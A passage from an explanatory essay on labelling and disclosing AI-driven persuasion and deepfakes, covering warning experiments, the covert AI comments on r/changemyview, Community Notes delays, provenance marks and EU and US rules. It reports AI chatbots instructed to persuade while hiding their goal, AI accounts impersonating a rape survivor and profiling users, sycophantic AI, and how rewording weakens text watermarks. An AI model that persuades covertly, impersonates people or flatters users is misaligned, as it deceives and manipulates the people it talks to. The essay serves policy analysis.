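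Another group read only that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this one did. The writers in the autocomplete experiment had also learned only that their assistant was biased, and they were no less influenced. Perhaps people treat unintended bias as an ordinary imperfection but become more careful when they suspect that someone wants to steer them. That would explain why Orchinik and Rand's warning, which mentioned manipulation, worked without naming a side. The comparison is only suggestive, because these experiments also differed in their topics and in how the AI influenced people.

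Even a specific warning may not reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter people and agree with them, in a study of 2,610 people. The more explicit labels lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. A label that only disclosed that it was an AI did not significantly change people's opinion of it. People may see little reason to resist advice that agrees with them. The "Sponsored" label in the chatbot bookshop also had little effect, although it revealed a commercial interest.

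Reducing persuasion can leave people with less accurate beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was instructed not to deceive anyone, and the warnings left people holding on more firmly to claims that most economists reject. Ballot's AI label likewise led people to keep more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. A warning gives people a reason to doubt the source but doesn't help them tell whether a particular claim is true.

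### Learning that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a confession in a video when they are told beforehand that the video is a deepfake. In the first two of their three experiments, with 175 and 275 participants, the video showed a fictional local official, John Carter, appearing to admit to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

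Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 after the deepfake with a warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning prevented about 63% of the video's effect. In the first experiment, warned participants also rated Carter as more guilty than the control group did (0.87 versus −0.40).

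The third experiment, with 223 participants, used a video of a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. Viewers who had read the warning still tended to believe the confession. Their belief averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 among people who saw a genuine version without a warning.

In each experiment, roughly half of the viewers who agreed that the video was fake still relied on what it showed to conclude that the person was guilty. So although some viewers may not have believed the warning, disbelief does not fully explain the video's influence.

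In the second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make people more likely to think this video was a deepfake. They seem to have become warier of video evidence in general, which would also make them doubt genuine recordings. When the researchers attached the specific warning to the real video, it also made some viewers think that video was fake.

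Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their framing of the task could explain some of the remaining influence. Carter was a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, much as filmgoers can consider a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the experiments cannot rule it out. The experiments are good evidence that a warning reduces a deepfake's influence, but weaker evidence that people would still believe a real official guilty because of a video they knew to be fake.

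Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. A deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Participants who had seen the video thought the politician more likely to be guilty, even when they had been warned that it was probably false. In the second experiment, some of them also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect. The politician and the accident were again fictional, so the same caution applies.

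### From early warnings to late disclosure

Across these experiments, people were less persuaded when they learned something that made the content look one-sided or false. Learning that the source was an AI can have that effect for a photograph, and possibly for medical advice from a supposed human, but rarely for a policy argument. Revealing the source's identity afterwards should therefore do little to change beliefs like our voter's. Revealing the source's intent afterwards could have more effect, because revealing it beforehand does reduce persuasion.

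Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people moved 12.6 points when they knew nothing about the chatbot's intent and 6.3 points when they knew from the start. If timing made no difference, telling the first group afterwards would also bring them down to 6.3 points, undoing half of the shift. The other half would remain because people who knew the chatbot's instructions still found its case partly convincing.

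The true figure could well be lower, because early warnings seem to work partly by changing the conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's intent reported more counterarguing, and twice as many openly disagreed with the chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. Our voter had no warning before her conversation, so she may have let weak claims pass that she would otherwise have challenged. To make up for this the next day, she would have to remember those claims and reconsider them.

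The share undone could also be higher than 0.5. Late labels have large effects in advertising, which suggests that a voter who discovers she has already been misled may react more strongly than someone who reads about a chatbot's instructions before talking to it.

In an experiment described by Spearing and colleagues, warning people beforehand that generative AI can make mistakes did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading article written by AI. But the warning made a later correction more effective, and together they eliminated the article's influence. If this holds more generally, an AI label with no immediate effect could still help people who later learn that a message was wrong.

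Researchers have hardly tested how revealing intent late affects beliefs. Smith and colleagues revealed a chatbot's hidden aim but did not ask about beliefs afterwards, and Costello and colleagues combined their disclosure with a rebuttal. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people learned after the second of four conversations that the chatbot could use their heart rate and pupil size. They rated the last two conversations as less persuasive but moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. However, the disclosure always came at the same point, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of growing used to the chatbot. Nobody asked participants to reconsider the first two topics after the disclosure.

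At the end of the survey, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told everyone that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. About 1,000 people had not been told this earlier, because they had seen either no label or only the AI label. The researchers did not ask for opinions again after this debriefing. If they had asked half of these 1,000 people for their final opinion only after the debriefing, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a late disclosure half as effective as the early one.

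## Late disclosure outside the laboratory

Late disclosure also happens to people who never signed up for a study, sometimes to more than a million at once. These cases show how long disclosure can take, how many people it reaches and how they react in public, but they rarely show what people believed before and after.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

The case most like our voter's conversation took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling members. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. In some,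 the AI posed as a rape survivor or as a Black person opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* describes how a separate AI searched members' earlier posts for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics to make the replies more effective.

Forum members award a "delta" when someone changes their view. The researchers counted 137 deltas for the AI accounts, or about eight for every 100 comments, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. PC Gamer's headline describes the AI posts as three to six times more persuasive than humans. A delta is better evidence of persuasion than an upvote, but it does not show how far the person's view moved or whether the change lasted.

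The researchers told the forum's moderators first, in what they called a "disclosure step". eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes their email, in which they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025) in a long post on 26 April 2025, one to six months after members had read the comments. Persuasion by AI on political questions fades considerably within a month, so some of the effect on Reddit had probably faded before members learned of the experiment.

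The researchers' hidden use of AI drew an angry reaction. Reddit made formal legal demands against them. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team decided not to publish its results, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports.

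People awarded the deltas before the disclosure, so the deltas cannot show whether the disclosure changed anyone's mind back. It is unclear whether anyone has since asked these people if they still hold their new views. A survey could compare them with members who awarded deltas to human commenters in the same months, but there are only 137 of them. If 70% of the comparison group still held their new view, a survey with 137 answers from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to about 54% in the group persuaded by AI.

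Members who had believed an invented survivor's story had more reason to reconsider than those persuaded by a logical argument. They would have needed to reread the comments to tell whether a story or an argument had persuaded them, but hundreds disappeared from Reddit overnight. The deletions also made it harder to follow Hey and colleagues' suggestion of repeating a claim when revealing its source.

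### Twitter's emails about Russian accounts

In January 2018, Twitter began emailing Americans who had interacted with accounts it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda around the 2016 US presidential election. Twitter (2018) first counted 677,775 people who had followed one of these accounts, or liked or retweeted its posts, during the election period. By 31 January, more than 14 months after the election, it had notified about 1.4 million people.

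In the email, which The Washington Times (2018) quotes, Twitter told recipients that it had suspended accounts "potentially connected to a propaganda effort" by an organisation linked to the Russian government, but not which account they had interacted with. Engadget's *Twitter now says 1.4 million users interacted with Russian spam* (2018) describes how Cyrus Farivar, a reporter who received the email, asked which account it was and what he was supposed to do with the information. He could not easily have identified the account himself, because Twitter had already removed the suspended accounts' posts from public view.

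The email was so vague that it probably corrected few beliefs. It did not identify a claim or a source that recipients would recognise. Similarly, the debriefing that left Greenspan and Loftus's students believing in the red jacket did not specify what to correct.

Many recipients may also have had little to correct. The accounts posted 175,993 tweets in the period Twitter investigated, but only about 8.4% (roughly 14,800) concerned the election. Some recipients may have received the email by mistake, because Twitter later concluded that 228 of the accounts were connected to Venezuela, not Russia.

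Twitter planned to send a small group of recipients a short survey about the notification process, but not about whether their beliefs had changed. It could have tested whether their beliefs had changed by delaying the email for a random part of its list and surveying everyone before the second batch went out. This test would have cost little and involved far more people than any of the laboratory experiments.

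### How long a correction takes to appear

X, formerly Twitter, also lets users correct one another through Community Notes. Volunteers propose a note to go under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Most notes add facts or context, so they work more like retractions or rebuttals than disclosures of a source. But some reveal that AI was involved. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, counted 38,054 English-language notes written in the system's first four years about AI-generated or digitally altered images and videos.

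Notes usually arrive after much of the audience has already seen the post. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. Half of the reposts that noted posts received in their first 36 hours came within the first 6.25 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar median of 15.3 hours, but a mean of 65.7 because some notes take many days. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that volunteers took a median of 10.4 hours to write the first note and another 7.2 to reach a verdict on it.

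Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Volunteers wrote 90 notes on Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police mugshot, but none gained enough agreement to appear.

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, although people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. When their AI writer and someone else both proposed a note for the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time.

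It is less clear that notes now reach readers much sooner. The AI writer finds posts through feeds based on users' requests and questions, and even in the fastest feed, half the posts are more than three hours old when they arrive. In a separate field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that successful notes by their AI took a median of 7.38 hours to be rated helpful, compared with 5.90 hours for human notes. That difference could be due to chance, and their AI was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later.

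Reusing notes could save more time, since false claims often come up again. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) found 916 posts on another platform, Bluesky, that repeated claims corrected by notes on X. For 48% of these posts, the note already existed when the post appeared, so readers could have seen the correction from the start. For the rest, the median wait would have been about half a day.

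### How many people a late note can reach

A note under a post is a late disclosure for people who have already read the post and an up-front disclosure, or close to one, for everyone who arrives afterwards. How many people could benefit from each kind of disclosure depends on how many views the post gets before the note appears.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 6,757 posts that received notes in 2023 and estimated what would have happened without the notes. The notes reduced later views by 13.5% but total views by only 5.5%. These figures imply that about 59% of the views came before the note, since 5.5 is 41% of 13.5. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time a note appears.

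Suppose a misleading video about the bus lanes would reach 100,000 people, once each, if nobody corrected it. The table applies both estimates and the 13.5% reduction in later views. It also uses an invented figure for the share of early viewers who return to the post and see the note, which is 5%.

| | 59% of views come first | 80% of views come first |
|---|---|---|
| Watch before the note appears | 59,000 | 80,000 |
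| Watch with the note in place | 35,500 | 17,300 |
| Never watch, because of the note | 5,500 | 2,700 |
| Early viewers who return and see the note | 3,000 | 4,000 |

In the first column, the note reaches about 38,500 people, but the video had already influenced only 3,000 of them. Completely reversing the video's effect on those 3,000 would undo only 5% of its effect on the early audience, and reversing half would undo 2.5%. The laboratory experiments measure how well a disclosure works on people who receive it, but outside the laboratory most people who need one may never receive it.

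Some authors also delete their posts after receiving a note, which makes it harder for early viewers to find the correction. Chuai and colleagues found that 17.3% of posts with a displayed note later disappeared, compared with 9.8% of posts for which volunteers had proposed a note that was not displayed.

Notifying people directly, as Twitter did in 2018, does not depend on their returning to the post. But notifying only those who interacted with a post would miss almost everyone who saw it. The average post in Slaughter's data had 2.73 million views and about 18,000 likes, replies and reposts combined, or one for every 150 views. At that rate, notices about the bus-lane video would reach only a few hundred of the 59,000 early viewers. Twitter also emailed the accounts' followers, but acknowledged that it did not reach everyone who had seen the posts. To reach many more viewers, a platform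 would have to record who viewed a post and for how long.

People behave differently when they see a note on a post. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a note reduced later reposts by 46%, and Chuai and colleagues put the reduction at 62%. Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may be less willing to support a post in public once it carries a note, even if they still agree with it. Mohammadi and colleagues review other research that found 13.2% more anger in replies after a note appeared. Neither reposts nor angry replies show whether people who had read the post before the note appeared changed their beliefs.

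### Labels that get lost

Labels for AI-generated images and videos could in principle appear as soon as someone posts them. Many AI tools attach provenance data to their files, which records where a file came from and whether AI made it. A platform can read this data during the upload and show viewers a label without needing volunteers to agree.

In practice the data often disappears. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried the data, and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see. Even intact, the data would have provided only an identity disclosure, since it recorded that the video was AI-generated and named OpenAI.

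Larger tests found that platforms labelled some AI-generated posts but missed many. For an October 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos.

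| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% |

Some of the gaps in labelling come from incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed because Meta had recorded their origin in a different part of the file.

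Content labeled on one platform may also appear without a label on another. If the first platform removes the provenance data, anyone who downloads a video and posts it elsewhere shares a copy with no record of its origin. A screenshot also lacks this record, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The report recommends adding a watermark, a signal hidden in the image or sound, because it survives more kinds of editing and can help recover the lost data.

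These audits counted how many posts received a label, but not how many people had watched before one appeared. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated his cabinet over the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. The video had no AI label, and more than 3 million people viewed it within days. The article adds that platforms have ways to detect AI videos but do not always flag them to viewers right away.

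Platforms have relied largely on creators to label their own work, and in December 2026 Instagram put more of the responsibility on them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). This may help with creators who forget, but someone who wants viewers to think a fake video is real has good reason to leave the label off. Those viewers will find out afterwards only if somebody else identifies the video as fake and can still reach them.

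## What the findings mean for labelling and provenance rules

Most current rules require disclosure before or during a message, when it can still reach everyone who sees the message. But the newest rules, written for AI, mainly require disclosure of the source's identity. If our voter lived in the European Union, the campaign's chatbot would have to tell her at the outset that it was an AI, but it would probably persuade her just as much.

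| Rule | When the disclosure must come | What it must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | By the start of the first interaction | That this is an AI |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes and some published text | By the first exposure | That AI generated or altered the content |
| EU AI Act, hidden marks | When somebody checks | That AI generated or altered the content |
| EU political advertising regulation | With the advertisement | That it is political advertising, who sponsors it and, if it used personal data, how it chose its audience |
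| EU product-placement rules | At a programme's start and end, and after advertising breaks | That the programme contains product placement |
| US Federal Trade Commission guidance | With the endorsement or advertisement | That this is advertising, or that the speaker has ties to the company |
| California AI Transparency Act | In the file when AI creates it | That AI generated or altered the content |

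### Europe's rules for AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. For chatbots, the duty to notify users falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the chatbot or has it developed and offers it under its own name. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". The notice has to make clear that the chatbot isn't human, but it can leave out the chatbot's purpose and sponsor.

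The organisation that uses the AI must label deepfakes. The label must be visible to each person when they first encounter the content, not just to the earliest viewers. A notice at the beginning of a video isn't enough if people are likely to start watching partway through. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that viewers must also be able to notice the label without special tools.

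Several kinds of AI influence fall outside these duties. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media is exempt unless they regularly earn money this way. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers would therefore see no label on an AI-written article in favour of the bus lanes if the campaign's policy adviser had checked it properly. The European Commission also lists autocomplete among the systems that do not interact directly with people, so the chatbot rule would not have covered the slanted writing assistant that shifted people's political opinions.

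The Act does not require anyone to label deepfakes made before August 2026, though the Commission encourages it. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July but did not postpone the duties for chatbots and deepfakes. It gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks to their output, and that deadline has just passed. The audits in which platforms failed to label many AI-generated posts took place before the marking duty applied to anyone, so they can't show how well that duty works.

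A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the rules on hidden marks and visible labels, but does not cover the duty for chatbots. In *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Munch (2026) reports that AI providers who sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for detecting them. Signatories that publish deepfakes promise to put labels where people notice them at once. The European Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026).

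### Rules for advertising, and California's law

EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires advertisers to disclose more of the information that gives people reason to discount a message. They must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they consider it a better model for persuasive AI than rules about whether content is authentic. A European voter would learn who paid for a poster about bus lanes, but the AI Act would not entitle her to know who was behind a chatbot making the same case.

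The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires broadcasters to identify product placement at the start and end of a programme and after advertising breaks. This is a sensible precaution because an early notice worked in one advertising experiment and a late notice worked in another.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, tells influencers to put disclosures in the endorsement itself. For a video, the disclosure should appear in the video, not only in the description below it. In a 2015 policy statement on advertisements disguised as other content, the FTC warned that a misleading first contact can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth. This principle applies whether or not a late disclosure corrects anyone's beliefs.

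Wittenberg and colleagues note that California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, includes provisions on "clear, conspicuous" disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. Large AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in these files, and they give users the option of adding a visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. The Act does not cover text, so a Californian voter chatting by text message depends on the state's separate rule for campaign texts.

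### How hidden marks work

An AI tool creates provenance data for an image by writing a note that AI made it, when, and with which system. It then computes a short code, called a hash, from the note and the image, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the image or the note since. The law firm PLMJ lists signed and time-stamped data like this among the methods in the code of practice.

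A signature can prove that a provenance record is genuine, but a screenshot or converted copy loses the record and looks like a file that never had one. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the draft code therefore also asked providers to embed watermarks.

An AI tool watermarks an image by slightly changing its pixels in a pattern set by a secret key. The pattern is invisible to people, but software with the key can detect it. For text, one method uses the key to select about half of the possible words at each step and makes the AI more likely to choose them. The detector later measures what share of the text's words were favoured in this way, which should be about 50% in ordinary text.

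Suppose a watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to around 65%. A 200-word message would then contain about 130 favoured words, a count that ordinary text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 messages. A 24-word message, about as long as the suggestions in the autocomplete experiment, would contain about 16, which ordinary text would reach about once in 13. A single campaign text is therefore often too short to identify reliably, and rewording it weakens the watermark. Providers can instead log what their AI wrote, or store a compact fingerprint of each output, and later compare a suspicious text with those records.

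People cannot see any of these marks, so somebody has to become suspicious, find the right tool and run a check. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person opens the detection tool to verify where something came from. Suppose our voter sees a fake photograph of a gridlocked junction on Monday and checks it on Friday. Legally, she has learned its origin on time, but the disclosure comes after four days in which the picture could influence her beliefs.

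She also learns little from it, because the marks show how content was made, not who made it. The Commission says providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, for privacy reasons. Knowing that AI was involved may be enough to discredit a photograph, but it seldom discredits a written argument.

Hidden marks lead to up-front disclosure only if platforms turn them into visible labels. The AI Act does not require this of platforms that only host other people's content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. But California's 2025 amendment requires large platforms, from January 2027, to tell users about provenance data they detect and bars them from knowingly removing it.

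### Disclose before or during the message

The case for early disclosure is well supported, mainly because a notice at the start can reach a post's whole audience. More than half of that audience has typically left by the time a correction appears, and few of those people are likely to come back.

There is only suggestive evidence that early disclosure also makes people less persuaded. Readers of the water story used information about a source only if they had it in advance. But labels on headlines worked best when shown late, and telling writers about their assistant's bias, early or late, had no effect. No experiment covered here compares the effects of early and late disclosure of a chatbot's persuasive aim on beliefs.

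Rules could also require sources to repeat the disclosure just before people act. A campaign's chatbot, for example, could have to state again whom it works for before asking for a signature or a donation. This would remind people who had forgotten the first notice, and it would come before any action they could not take back. It would also be cheap, but nobody seems to have tested it with a persuasive chatbot.

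### State the purpose and the sponsor

Disclosing the intent to persuade up front is the best-supported change to what labels say. It roughly halved a chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and a more general warning worked about as well in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

The evidence for naming the sponsor without stating the purpose is weaker. Naming the sponsor lowered people's liking for brands on average, but more than half of the people who saw the "Sponsored" label in the chatbot bookshop still chose a sponsored book. A political sponsor's name might do more, because voters often know what a campaign wants, but the evidence for this is at best suggestive.

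A notice covering identity, sponsor and purpose could be short. The bus-lane campaign's chatbot might open by saying that it is an AI run by the campaign to win support for the lanes. This would probably reduce persuasion by less than the disclosure in the experiment did, because participants there also learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which is itself a reason for distrust. If the law required chatbots to state their goal, an honest campaign would have no such instruction to reveal. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing a chatbot that openly states its aim with one whose hidden aim they expose.

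Disclosure would also make campaigns with accurate information less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments could use chatbots to inform people and build support for policies. A health agency that had to announce that it intended to persuade people to get vaccinated might persuade fewer of them. Some people might not reply to the chatbot at all, which the experiment could not measure because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

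### Notify people afterwards, and answer false claims

Few studies outside the laboratory have tested whether notifying people afterwards restores their earlier beliefs. Twitter missed an opportunity to find out when it sent users vague emails about Russian accounts. A more useful notice would identify the message, who was behind it and what it had claimed.

A campaign that uses a chatbot can do this much more easily than a social media platform can. It has the phone number of everyone who replied, and it can keep a record of what the chatbot told each of them. A regulator that found a violation could order the campaign to contact those people. Our voter might then receive a message reminding her of her 3 March chat about bus lanes, naming the campaign behind it, and correcting the claim that journeys would be 20% shorter. The notice would omit that correction for anyone whose chat hadn't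 mentioned journey times, to avoid introducing them to the false claim.

There is good evidence that adding a rebuttal to the notice works in the short term. A rebuttal from a second AI worked in a study by Costello and colleagues, and written rebuttals have also worked. No one has tested how long the effect lasts for AI conversations, or whether the notice needs a full conversation or only a paragraph. If the campaign's figures were accurate but selective, the notice would have to supply what the campaign left out. That gives whoever writes the notice some influence, so a rival campaign should probably not write it.

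The AI Act's labelling duties do not require anyone to contact people who missed a disclosure. US law has a precedent for correcting advertisements. In 1977, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that made the manufacturer of Listerine state in future advertising that the mouthwash did not help prevent colds or sore throats. But people who had believed the old advertisements would see this correction only if they saw the new ones.

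Notifying individuals also reduces their privacy, because somebody has to keep their conversations. A campaign could delete the conversations after a fixed period, perhaps a few weeks after the vote, when much of the persuasion would have faded anyway.

### Reasons to label even if beliefs do not change

Labels have purposes other than correcting beliefs. People may have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if knowing makes no difference to their opinion. Our voter might not mind hearing the case for bus lanes from an AI but not want to spend ten minutes confiding in one about her commute. The European Commission gives personal autonomy and informed decisions as reasons for Article 50, alongside reducing deception. For these purposes, a label can work even if her support for the lanes stays at 62, provided she noticed and understood it.

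Wittenberg and colleagues similarly distinguish labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn it could mislead. The first kind applies to harmless and misleading content alike, so its designers may want it to inform people without changing what they do. In their experiments, the label "AI-generated" had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. Such a label would probably do little to slow the spread of fake images, but it could still tell viewers how an image was made.

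Disclosure rules also make it easier to hold organisations to account, because checking whether a chatbot identified itself is much easier than proving that it changed anyone's vote. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected violation, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Hidden marks help even if ordinary readers never look for them, because journalists, researchers and regulators can check for them. If the rules also required a chatbot to name its sponsor, investigators would know whom to question.

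Labels may also deter concealment, because organisations that hide their use of AI can lose trust when people find out. In the CDC experiment, trust in the agency fell by 0.51 points out of 7 when its AI use was exposed, whereas labelling its posts reduced their credibility by 0.18 points. If the agency valued a point of trust and a point of credibility equally, hiding the AI would benefit it only if the chance of discovery were below about 35%. The comparison is rough because trust in the agency matters for all its later messages, not just one post. Concealment is therefore riskier for a permanent institution than for a campaign group that will dissolve after the vote. The group has less trust to protect, so the threat of a fine is more necessary to deter it.

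The deterrence argument depends on people finding out that a source was concealed. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to invest in detection and late disclosure, even if late disclosure returns few people to their earlier beliefs. But the deterrent effect is untested, because these experiments measured how the public reacts to concealment, not whether organisations then conceal less.

### Objections to labels

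AI labels can make people doubt things that are true. Wittenberg and colleagues describe research in which the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. A label could reduce this by stating what the AI did, such as translating or illustrating an article. The AI Act already exempts spelling corrections, minor changes to a photograph's colours and similar edits from hidden marking, which keeps AI marks off much content that is essentially human.

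Rules could also reserve the strongest warnings for misleading content. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labelling an image as manipulated lowered belief in a post by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as labelling it "AI-generated". But all of their images were misleading, so the experiment did not test how such labels affect belief in accurate ones. Someone also has to decide which images deserve the warning, and with Community Notes that decision often comes after much of the audience has seen the post. An automatic AI label is faster but less informative, so platforms might show it first and add the warning later.

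Another worry is that people will take anything without a label for human work. How wrong they would be depends on how much AI content gets a label. If a is the share of posts that AI made and d is the share of those that carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is

a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

Suppose AI made 20% of the images in a feed and platforms labelled a third of them, about the rate in the first platform audit. An unlabelled image would then have a 14% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% if there were no labels. At present, then, a missing label is only weak evidence that an image isn't AI-made. If platforms labelled 90% of AI images, the chance would fall to 2.4%, but the unlabelled tenth would probably include many of the images made to deceive.

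Labelling more content is the obvious remedy, and the new marking duty should help. Platforms could also use signed provenance data to show which photographs are verified as coming from a camera and which have no record of origin. Viewers would then have a reason to trust some images without treating every unlabelled one as real. No one has tested whether they would notice the difference.

Labels may also lose their effect as people get used to them. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit notices to the context. But it allows them to omit the notice only when there is almost no doubt that people are dealing with an AI, so many chatbots will carry one even though most of their users already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed each participant their intent disclosure only once, and they acknowledge that its effect might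 also weaken with repetition. Rules could limit intent disclosure to chatbots whose operators want to change people's opinions or sell them something, so that it remains unusual enough to notice. Researchers could test whether that is enough by showing people the same disclosure every day for a month.

The hardest problem for intent disclosure is that campaigns can lie about their purpose. The bus-lane campaign could describe its chatbot as a neutral information service, and a voter who believed this might be less careful than if she had seen no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that declarations of purpose should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the declaration with the chatbot's instructions and with a sample of its conversations. If the instructions were neutral but the chatbot argued for the lanes in nine conversations out of ten, the auditor could see that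 in the sample.

Some of the legal powers for such audits already exist. The Digital Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant documents. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own model and systems that are part of the largest platforms. A campaign that builds its chatbot on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority instead. In both cases, Article 50 requires a statement that the chatbot is an AI, which auditors can check, but it does not require a declaration of what the chatbot is trying to do.
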